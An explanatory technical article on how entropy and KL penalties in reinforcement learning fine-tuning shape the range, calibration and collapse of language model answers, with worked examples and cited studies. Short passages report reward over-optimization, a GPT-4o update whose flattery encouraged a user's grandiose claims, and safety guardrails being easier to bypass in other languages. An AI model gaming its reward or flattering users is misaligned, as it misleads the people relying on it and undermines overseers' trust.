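# Side effects of penalizing output variance during reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

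## What does it mean to penalize variance in a language model's outputs?

Penalizing output variance means adding a term to a language model's training objective that lowers the model's score when its outputs vary. Developers use such terms mostly during reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a late stage of training in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. "Variance" is used loosely here because text has no average value to deviate from. The terms instead use related measures: how unpredictable the next word is, how often repeated answers agree, and how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself.

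A model's answers to the same question can vary because the model is unreliable, because it lacks the knowledge to settle the question, or because the question has many good answers. A penalty on variance applies equally in all three cases, which raises the concern about side effects. After such training, a model that gives the same answer every time may be right, or it may still be guessing without the variation that was the only visible sign of it.

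### One step of training

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy. A setting called temperature changes how the software draws tokens. Near zero, it almost always takes the most likely token, and higher settings increase the chance of drawing unlikely ones.

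In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly.

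Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the reward model with a checker. DeepSeek used such checkers to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A rule compared the final answers to math problems with the known answers, and a compiler ran code against test cases.

Much of this work uses an algorithm from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of responses to one prompt and grades each against the rest of the group. The grade, or advantage, of response i is

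A(i) = (reward(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the policy produces five responses, three ending in 408, which is correct, and two in 398. Correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. The group mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one has −1.22. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the other two. The policy will then answer 408 somewhat more often.

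If all five responses end in 398, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a group whose responses all receive the same score drops out of the update, however many of them are wrong. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

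GRPO also restrains changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping compares the current policy with the slightly older copy that produced the samples, and removes the incentive to change a response's probability too much in one round. The KL penalty penalizes distance from a reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from before reinforcement learning began. The weight of this penalty, β, varies a lot between projects. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which lets the policy move far from its starting point over many stages, even though each stage is penalized.

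(Reinforcement learning papers also use "variance" for noise in the training signal. Subtracting the group mean reduces that noise. It isn't a penalty on varied answers.)

### Sampling, wording and drift

Three sorts of variation matter for what follows, and each has its own remedy.

Sampling variation is the difference among answers when the same prompt is run many times, as in the five answers above. Wording variation is the difference among answers when the prompt changes but the right answer doesn't. For example, the policy might answer 408 to the bare question but 398 once the user adds "my teacher is sure it's 398", even if it gives the same answer to each prompt every time. Drift is the change in the policy over training, relative to the reference model.

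*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between repeated samples and paraphrased prompts. It also cautions that sampling at a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because it makes the model produce tokens it would normally avoid.

| Variation | Where it appears | Term in training | What the term does |
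|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Repeated responses to one prompt | Entropy bonus | Raises it |
| Sampling | Repeated responses to one prompt | Entropy penalty, or a reward for certainty or agreement | Lowers it |
| Wording | Responses to reworded or reframed prompts | Consistency training | Lowers it |
| Drift | Policy compared with reference model | KL penalty | Lowers it |

The top two rows describe opposite interventions that often share a name. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its distribution spread out. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) explains that the bonus is meant to keep the policy exploring so that it doesn't over-reinforce a few choices and get stuck. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) instead uses negative entropy as the reward, which pushes the policy toward confident, peaked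 predictions.

"Entropy regularization" can mean either penalizing or rewarding entropy. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) traces the first practice to Grandvalet and Bengio, who in 2004 minimized the entropy of predictions on unlabeled data, and the second to Pereyra and colleagues, who in 2017 penalized predictions whose entropy was too low. A result about "entropy regularization" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

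Like an entropy penalty, an agreement reward discourages variation among a model's responses to the same prompt. It rewards a response for matching the policy's other responses, whether or not the shared answer is right. Consistency training also needs no labeled correct answers. It trains a model to give similar outputs across samples, wordings or contexts, so some versions also reduce sampling variation.

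### Entropy and KL divergence in numbers

For a distribution p over possible answers y, entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

A policy that answers 408 with probability 0.6 and 398 with probability 0.4 has an entropy of −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673. The maximum for two answers is 0.693, when each has probability 0.5. A policy that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions. With p as the policy and q as the reference model,

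KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

It is zero when the two are identical. Take the 60/40 distribution as the reference, and consider four places where training might leave the policy:

| Policy: share of 408 / share of 398 | Entropy | KL from the 60/40 reference |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 40 / 60 | 0.673 | 0.081 |

In the first row, the policy's entropy is unchanged and the KL penalty is zero. In the last row, the policy's most likely answer has switched from the right one to the wrong one, but its entropy is still the same. So a KL penalty does not, by itself, make answers more alike. It keeps the policy near the reference model's spread, which means it also resists an increase in spread. The range of answers that remains when a reward pushes against the penalty has to be calculated separately.

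A KL penalty can constrain a policy tightly or hardly at all, depending on the size of its coefficient β. In the plain objective, expected reward minus β times KL, going from 60/40 to a policy that always answers 408 gains 0.4 in reward. The penalty for that complete collapse is about 0.02 at a β of 0.04 and about 0.0005 at a β of 0.001. These figures shouldn't be applied to a real training run, where responses can be thousands of tokens long and the divergence adds up along them.

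Training code usually measures variation in tokens, while people care about variation in answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position and averages it over the response. A policy that alternates between "408", "It's 408" and "The product is 408" has some token entropy although its answer never changes. Penalizing token entropy therefore reduces variation in phrasing as well as in content.

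### Calibration and pass@k

Calibration, another measure that recurs in the evidence, is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls a predictor calibrated if, among its predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy: a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong 30% of the time.

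The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Say a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it reports 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%. On the other 40 it reports 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

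A low ECE can mislead, though. This model got 69 questions right in all. If it had reported 69% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the user could not have told which answers to doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note this weakness and add that the result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It can reveal a loss of variety that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. For example, one policy might have a 60% chance of solving each problem in a set, while another always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 60% with one attempt per problem. With five attempts, the second policy still scores 60%, but the first reaches about 99%, because the probability of five failures in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

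### Doubt across answers and doubt within an answer

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the birth year of a minor composer. Six responses give 1871 and four give 1874, all stated as fact. The uncertainty shows only when the responses are compared, so a person who asks once gets a year with no sign that it is uncertain.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, find that this mismatch is common. Repeated queries can produce divergent answers, while the individual responses typically carry no hedge, or one unrelated to the divergence. They fine-tune a model on its own responses after adding hedges that match the variation. The model then expresses its uncertainty more accurately, while the distribution of its answers hardly changes. A stability term could do the opposite, reducing the spread of answers while leaving each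 response as unhedged as before.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a way to score how well a model's wording reflects its intrinsic uncertainty. The method measures uncertainty by how much repeated samples conflict, and uses another language model to judge how decisive the wording sounds. A score of 1 means that the wording matches the uncertainty. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7.

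Training responses to agree could inflate a raw score of this kind. If all ten responses gave 1871 without hedging, the confidence of their wording would perfectly match the lack of spread in their answers, even if the composer was born in 1874. The paper's preferred metric partly guards against this by averaging over confidence levels, so a model can't score well just by being confident most of the time.

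Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that a language model can convey confidence through token probabilities, explicit statements such as "I am 80% sure", and behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly calibrated on another. Researchers can use the token probabilities, but users generally see only the text.

A model's answers to a prompt can vary for different reasons. In the composer's case, they vary because the model doesn't know the answer, which is called epistemic uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives niche technical facts and events after the end of training as typical sources of this uncertainty. It contrasts these with the aleatoric uncertainty of storytelling, where one prompt has many equally valid continuations. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can also know an answer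 and still vary its output, because the question is ambiguous or several phrasings are equally correct.

A 60/40 split between two birth years and a 60/40 split between two good opening lines for a story both have an entropy of 0.673 nats, so an entropy penalty applies equally to both.

### Why developers want stability, and when variation helps

The simplest reason to penalize variance is that people expect a product to behave the same way each time. Novikova and colleagues consider inconsistency most harmful in medical, legal and financial uses, where someone may act on whichever answer the model happened to give. In more ordinary products, it mostly frustrates people.

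Another motive is to prevent training failures, and limiting the policy's drift is the standard defense against them. Reinforcement learning has a reputation for sudden spikes in the training loss and for crashes. Even a run that finishes can over-optimize, which means the policy finds bad outputs that score well. Lambert's examples are repeated text, abrupt switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

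One of DeepSeek's models mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the team added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, but a comparison with and without the reward showed a slight loss of performance.

Flattery is also partly a matter of wording variation, because the model's judgment of a claim changes with how attached the user seems to it. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that it encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Lambert ties such behavior to preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident. People can also exploit sensitivity to wording deliberately. Novikova and colleagues cite work in which safety guardrails were easier to get around in languages other than English. Switching languages would not help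 if the model responded the same way to every version of a harmful request.

However, some variation is useful. GRPO cannot learn from a group of outputs that all receive the same score. Several teams that train reasoning models, including the Magistral and Skywork OR-1 teams, dropped the KL penalty to give the policy more room to explore. Lambert connects this choice to longer training runs and to rewards that are harder to over-optimize.

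Variation also helps after training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, averaged 77.9% with single answers on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Taking the most common answer among several samples raised the score to 86.7%, a gain that depends on the samples sometimes disagreeing. For brainstorming or fiction, ten versions of one idea are little more useful than one. Novikova and colleagues also see a use for inconsistency in education, provided someone sets the amount carefully, because a student who gets two different answers has a reason to check.

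## What does a KL penalty do to the range of answers?

The range of answers under a KL penalty can be calculated from the reward, the reference model and the penalty's weight β. At the weights developers commonly use, the penalty does little to preserve lower-scoring answers. If two answers have equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. A policy trained without the penalty can produce an even narrower range of answers. Papers disagree about whether the KL penalty reduces diversity or protects it, and much of the disagreement arises because they compare it with different baselines.

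### The distribution that training aims at

The objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y, and R(y) is the reward for it. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ]

The bottom of the fraction resembles a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, fixes that and defines a new distribution:

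π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so the optimal policy is π*. This policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

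Take the earlier arithmetic problem, with its 60/40 split between 408 (right, reward 1) and 398 (wrong, reward 0).

| β | Multiplier for the right answer | Share of 408 | Share of 398 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 62.4% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.997% | 0.003% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | nearly 100% | about 1 in 100 billion |

For arithmetic this is what the developer wants. Questions with several right answers are more awkward. Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30", and the reference model answers 23 with probability 60%, 29 with probability 20%, and 27, which isn't prime, with probability 20%. At β = 1 the optimum is 68.7% for 23, 22.9% for 29 and 8.4% for 27. At β = 0.1 it is 75%, 25% and 0.001%. The wrong answer almost disappears, but 23 stays three times as likely as 29 at every β, because both get the same multiplier. *Potential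 emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general rule that, among responses with equal reward, the optimum keeps the reference proportions.

Entropy in this example falls from 0.95 to 0.56, even though the policy has lost only a wrong answer. A drop in entropy therefore doesn't prove that the policy has lost good answers.

Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did for *DeepSeek-R1*, weakens the penalty. If every round reaches its optimum, each one multiplies every answer's probability by another factor of exp(R/β), up to normalization. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that m rounds at weight β then end where a single round at β/m would. Ten rounds at β = 1 turn a 60/40 split between two answers into 99.997/0.003. The equivalence between m rounds and one holds only at the optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from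 Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i. The two have the same optimum in theory, but the resets worked better, so the result also depends on how training approaches the optimum.

### Why the target itself can be narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective often has a narrow optimum, so even perfect training would produce a policy with a narrow range of answers. The usual explanations for lost diversity are instead too little exploration during training or a poor optimizer.

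If a reward model scores two poems 0.1 apart and the reference model finds them equally likely, the optimal policy with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring poem exp(100) times as likely, which is more than 10^43. A gap of 0.1 in a learned score doesn't justify so strong a preference. But reward models produce continuous scores that rarely tie, so the optimal policy for RLHF with a small β puts nearly all its probability on one response.

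When the reference probabilities differ as well, β decides which answer wins. Two responses are equally likely at the optimum only if

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the policy will favor the rarer answer once β falls below 0.132, and the trained policy did switch to it between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The policy gives both answers often only when β is near the crossover, and a developer with thousands of prompts can't tune β for each one.

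When rewards are tied, the argument is weaker than the paper's title suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, a reference model that strongly prefers one right answer already isn't multimodal, and the KL penalty only preserves that preference. This is a fair criticism of a method that developers hope will find rare solutions, but the penalty didn't cause the lack of variety.

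Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the equality condition holds for every good answer. The developer sets a threshold for "good". Within each batch, the algorithm picks the good response z that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every other good response y the reward

R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. In the prime number example at β = 0.1, 23 keeps its reward of 1 and 29 gets 1 + 0.1 × ln 3 = 1.11. The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference for 23, so the optimal policy splits 50/50 between the two answers.

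GX-Chen and colleagues first tried this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Under the ordinary KL penalty, across several values of β, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs learned the required format and still produced the two numbers about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred. Any that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum, since the optimum never reverses the reference model's preference between equally rewarded answers. The experiment therefore shows both that the optimum favors a narrow range of answers and that training can fail to reach it.

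They also trained a smaller Qwen model on open-ended chat prompts, using a reward model to score the responses. RLOO in the table is another algorithm that compares responses within a group.

| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
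| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gains in quality are encouraging, but the evidence on diversity is weaker. GRPO hardly reduced the number of distinct answers to begin with, given a standard error of about 0.25, and MARA did not restore the semantic diversity that training removed, possibly because it evens out responses, and differently worded responses can mean the same thing. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%, but broader measures of chemical variety stayed about the same.

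### Divided opinions

Reward models learn from the choices of people who disagree, and Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) work out what happens to that disagreement in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The standard way to fit a reward model assumes that the odds of people preferring one response to another equal the exponential of the difference in reward. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the odds are 1.5 and the rewards differ by ln 1.5, or 0.405.

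If 60% of people prefer A to B and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy makes A 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as B. At β = 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the population. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5^10, or about 58, and the policy gives A 98% of the time. With an 80/20 preference split and the same β, it gives A 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so a modest majority preference can nearly eliminate the minority's preferred answer.

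Some researchers attribute the loss of minority answers to the KL penalty, which is slightly odd because a larger penalty reduces the loss. The penalty's coefficient, β, controls two effects at once. KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus entropy. The cross-entropy term penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference model, and the entropy term rewards spreading probability over more responses. A developer who raises β to keep minority answers therefore also ties the policy more closely to the reference model.

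The proposed remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight α and keeps β as the weight on cross-entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(R(y)/α). With β still at 0.1 and α raised to 0.2, the 60/40 split of opinion becomes 88/12 instead of 98/2. At α = 1 it stays at 60/40. Raising α to 0.2 would also narrow the gap between the two primes, with the policy answering 23 about 63% of the time, 29 about 37%, and the wrong answer 0.2%.

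Slocum and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, using a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. On all nine combinations of measures they tried, their method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the sampling temperature did. On the hardest grade-school math problems, with 128 attempts per problem, their method beat ordinary DPO by 10%. Ordinary DPO was better on easy and medium problems, where spreading attempts over several strategies wastes some of them. Because the experiments used DPO, they support the formula for the optimum more than any claim about how reinforcement learning reaches it.

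Matching the population is also not always desirable. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of the datasets, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be noise. If people are making mistakes, exaggerating the majority can correct them. But the penalty exaggerates the majority in the same way whether raters disagree because they hold different values or because some of them clicked carelessly.

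### Compared with no penalty at all

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Its argument is that multiplying a positive probability by an exponential never gives zero, so every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability. This is true, but it is a very weak guarantee. At β = 0.001, no one will ever sample the wrong answer 398, because its probability is below 1 in 10^430.

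Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, make a stronger case by studying training without the penalty. They treat planning as finding a path through a network, where many paths may be correct and each correct one earns a reward of 1. They prove that, without a KL penalty, the policy on average moves further from an even spread over the correct next steps, even after it stops making mistakes. With the penalty, any step that keeps some probability has its reference probability multiplied by an exponential, much as in the formula above.

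Experiments with a one-layer transformer and a random network of 100 nodes confirmed this. Without the penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and eventually produced only one path for each pair. Further training reduced its accuracy on new pairs. With the penalty, it kept many paths, but its training accuracy stayed below 100%, and a stronger penalty gave more variety and less accuracy. The paper calls this a double-edged effect because the penalty preserves useful variety if the base model is capable but holds back learning if it is weak.

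The drift after perfect accuracy would not carry over directly to GRPO, where a group of all-correct responses produces no update. Wang and colleagues use the raw reward, so every correct path the model samples becomes more likely, and chance differences between batches build up.

But GRPO can drift before it gets that far. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace lost diversity to the practice of maximizing average reward. The average weights each outcome by its current probability, so common outcomes get larger updates. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a, they derive

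rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

In the prime number example, the average reward is 0.8, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.2. The push on 23 is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the push on 29 is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gap between the two answers widens even though they are equally good.

Sinha and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop that makes collapse inevitable. But when rewards are tied, their equation implies that the drift slows as errors disappear, because the advantage of the right answers equals the remaining probability of wrong ones. The equation also describes an objective without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty changes the optimum to one in which the answer 29 stays at 25%.

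This explains how the penalty can seem both to cause collapse and to protect against it. With β at zero, every split between 23 and 29 earns the same average reward, so the final mix depends on chance and on which answer started out more likely. Any positive β makes 75/25 the unique optimum, so the penalty preserves variety that training without it might lose. But it preserves little of the reference model's variety beyond the proportions among tied answers. The protection is also weak when β is small. Going from 75/25 to 100/0 lowers the objective by only 0.288 × β, or 0.003 units of reward at β = 0.01, which may be why GX-Chen and colleagues saw runs collapse to a single number despite the penalty.

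A KL penalty behaves similarly in a harder test, where the reward itself favors certainty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) added a KL penalty (β = 0.005) to four such rewards. The penalty slowed the loss of entropy but did not prevent the eventual collapse.

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling to remove the advantage of common outcomes. The method divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If six responses in a group of eight give 23 and two give 29, the rewards become 1/0.75 = 1.33 and 1/0.25 = 4. At equilibrium, each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward, so the two primes end at 50% each.

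They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, where they could measure what fraction of the solutions a trained model found. All methods used the same KL penalty.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, though on tasks that suit the method well. The algorithm has to recognize when two responses reach the same outcome, which is easy for a causal graph and hard for an essay. It is also sensitive to group size. On the causal puzzles, recovery was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32, and 42.2% with groups of 64. Making probability proportional to reward also means that mediocre answers remain fairly common, since an answer with half the reward of the best one would still appear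 half as often.

### Does a different divergence help?

The penalty discussed so far is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the policy's responses. The forward version, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's responses and grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing any one of them approaches zero. Textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering, which suggests that forward KL would better preserve the range of answers.

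GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from a different situation. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL picks one peak and forward KL stretches the curve over both. The bell curve has to compromise because it can't have two peaks. A language model can, so with either divergence it could in principle match a target with many peaks. The question is again what the target looks like. For a forward KL penalty they derive

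π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, the 60/40 arithmetic problem goes to 96.2/3.8, a good deal softer than the 99.997/0.003 of reverse KL. But equally rewarded answers still keep their reference ratio. What forward KL preserves here is mostly the wrong answer.

The table applies each of these objectives to the prime number prompt, with β = 0.1 wherever there is a penalty.

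| Objective | 23 | 29 | 27 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Reward only | any split | any split | 0% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 75% | 25% | 0.001% |
| Forward KL penalty | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.8% |
| Separate entropy weight, α = 0.2 | 63.2% | 36.5% | 0.2% |
| MARA with reverse KL | 50% | 50% | 0.001% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 50% | 50% | 0% |

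Two experimental papers nonetheless credit forward KL with better results. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute falling pass@k scores to reverse KL and replace it with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related symmetric measure. Their method improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k over GRPO on math and database queries, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. However, the method also changes which prompts get a penalty. Before training, they separate the prompts that the model already answers almost perfectly from those it still has to learn. They apply the penalty only to the first group, using correct answers sampled from the original model. The gain could come from practicing problems the model could already solve, or from leaving the harder ones unpenalized, as much as from replacing reverse KL.

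Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL, but in a different sense. They show that maximizing reward plus a small entropy bonus amounts to minimizing reverse KL toward a distribution weighted by reward. As the bonus shrinks to zero, that distribution concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. Their algorithm instead gives each response in a group a target share based on its reward, and penalizes the squared gap between that share and the policy's. On a benchmark of hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, it reached 43.9% of the best known quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. The algorithm does not use forward KL, which the team found could make training unstable. It also replaces a target that has one peak with a target that has many, the change that GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis predicts would matter.

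### What training code actually penalizes

All of these formulas assume that the software penalizes the KL divergence it is supposed to. Often it doesn't. No one can sum over every possible response, so the code estimates the divergence from the responses it has sampled. Two estimators are common. For each token, let r be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Then

K1 = −log r

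K3 = r − 1 − log r

When a policy's split between two one-token answers moves from 60/40 to 90/10, the K1 estimate of the KL divergence is 0.405 for the common answer and −1.386 for the rare one. The K3 estimate is 0.072 for the common answer and 1.614 for the rare one. Weighted by 90% and 10%, both estimates average 0.226, which is the true divergence. K3 is popular because it varies less from sample to sample.

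Learning, however, depends on the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the policy, and two estimators with the same average can have different gradients. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warn that differentiating a KL estimate usually gives the wrong gradient, so training does not enforce the intended penalty. The code can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested combinations of estimator and placement on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters learning competition mathematics.

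| Estimator and place | What the gradient does | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Follows reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Averages zero, so it only adds noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Follows forward KL at each token | Stable |

A developer who adds K1 to the loss has no KL penalty, whatever β is. GRPO, which many papers describe as using reverse KL, behaves more like forward KL. The β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* therefore can't simply be plugged into the exponential formula, because GRPO's optimum should be softer than the one calculated for reverse KL. GRPO's correction also depends on sampling. If the policy has reduced a token's probability to almost zero, the push to restore it is very large when the token is sampled, but that almost never happens.

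Using K1 in the reward produced more accurate models. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement over GRPO's version was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy and stability, so we don't yet know which version leaves a wider range of answers. The comparison still matters for interpreting older results, because two papers that report "a KL penalty of 0.05" may have used different penalties, or one may have used no penalty at all.

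The code sums the KL penalty over tokens, and a final answer may be two tokens long while the reasoning before it is two thousand. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that a policy trained to agree with itself can therefore collapse its final answers with little penalty, while making its reasoning uniform would incur a penalty that grows with length. It excludes the answer tokens from both the reward update and the penalty, so that the policy can reach agreement only by changing how it reasons.

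### Training without the penalty

*CARE-RFT* (2026) explains why dropping the reference penalty, as the Magistral and Skywork OR-1 teams did, can help exploration. Reverse KL grows without limit as the reference probability of a token approaches zero, so it discourages unfamiliar steps that might lead to a new kind of solution. In the paper's experiments, training without the penalty improved mathematics scores more but preserved calibration and factual accuracy less well.

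Without the reference penalty, clipping still limits each update. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider some limit of this kind essential because, in practice, the samples often come from a slightly outdated policy. But limiting each update doesn't stop a long training run from moving the policy far from its starting point.

When Shah and colleagues delayed updates so that samples were badly out of date, training was unstable without a reference penalty. It was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, even at a β of 0.005. With fresh samples, lower values of β gave higher scores.

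The evidence on variety is less favorable to the penalty than the small path-planning experiments suggest. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared GRPO without a KL term, GRPO with reverse KL, and DAPO, an open-source recipe without a reference penalty. All three had lower pass@k than the base model, and GRPO with reverse KL did worst on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The trained models could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Wang and colleagues' toy model kept its variety under a penalty strong enough to reduce its training accuracy, and few developers of reasoning models would accept that loss of accuracy.

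## Why does entropy fall during reinforcement learning, and what does an entropy bonus change?

Rewarding correct answers usually lowers entropy even when nothing in the objective penalizes variation. The answers a model already favors tend to be the right ones, so the reward mostly makes common answers more common. An entropy bonus counteracts this, but vocabularies are so large that a plain bonus can produce nonsense before it produces useful variety. Newer methods encourage entropy only at selected tokens. These methods keep entropy up and often improve the results of repeated sampling, but their effect on single-answer accuracy differs a lot between studies.

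### One update on three tokens

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how much one training step changes entropy. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If each logit can move independently and the step is small, then

change in H ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), π(a) A(a) )

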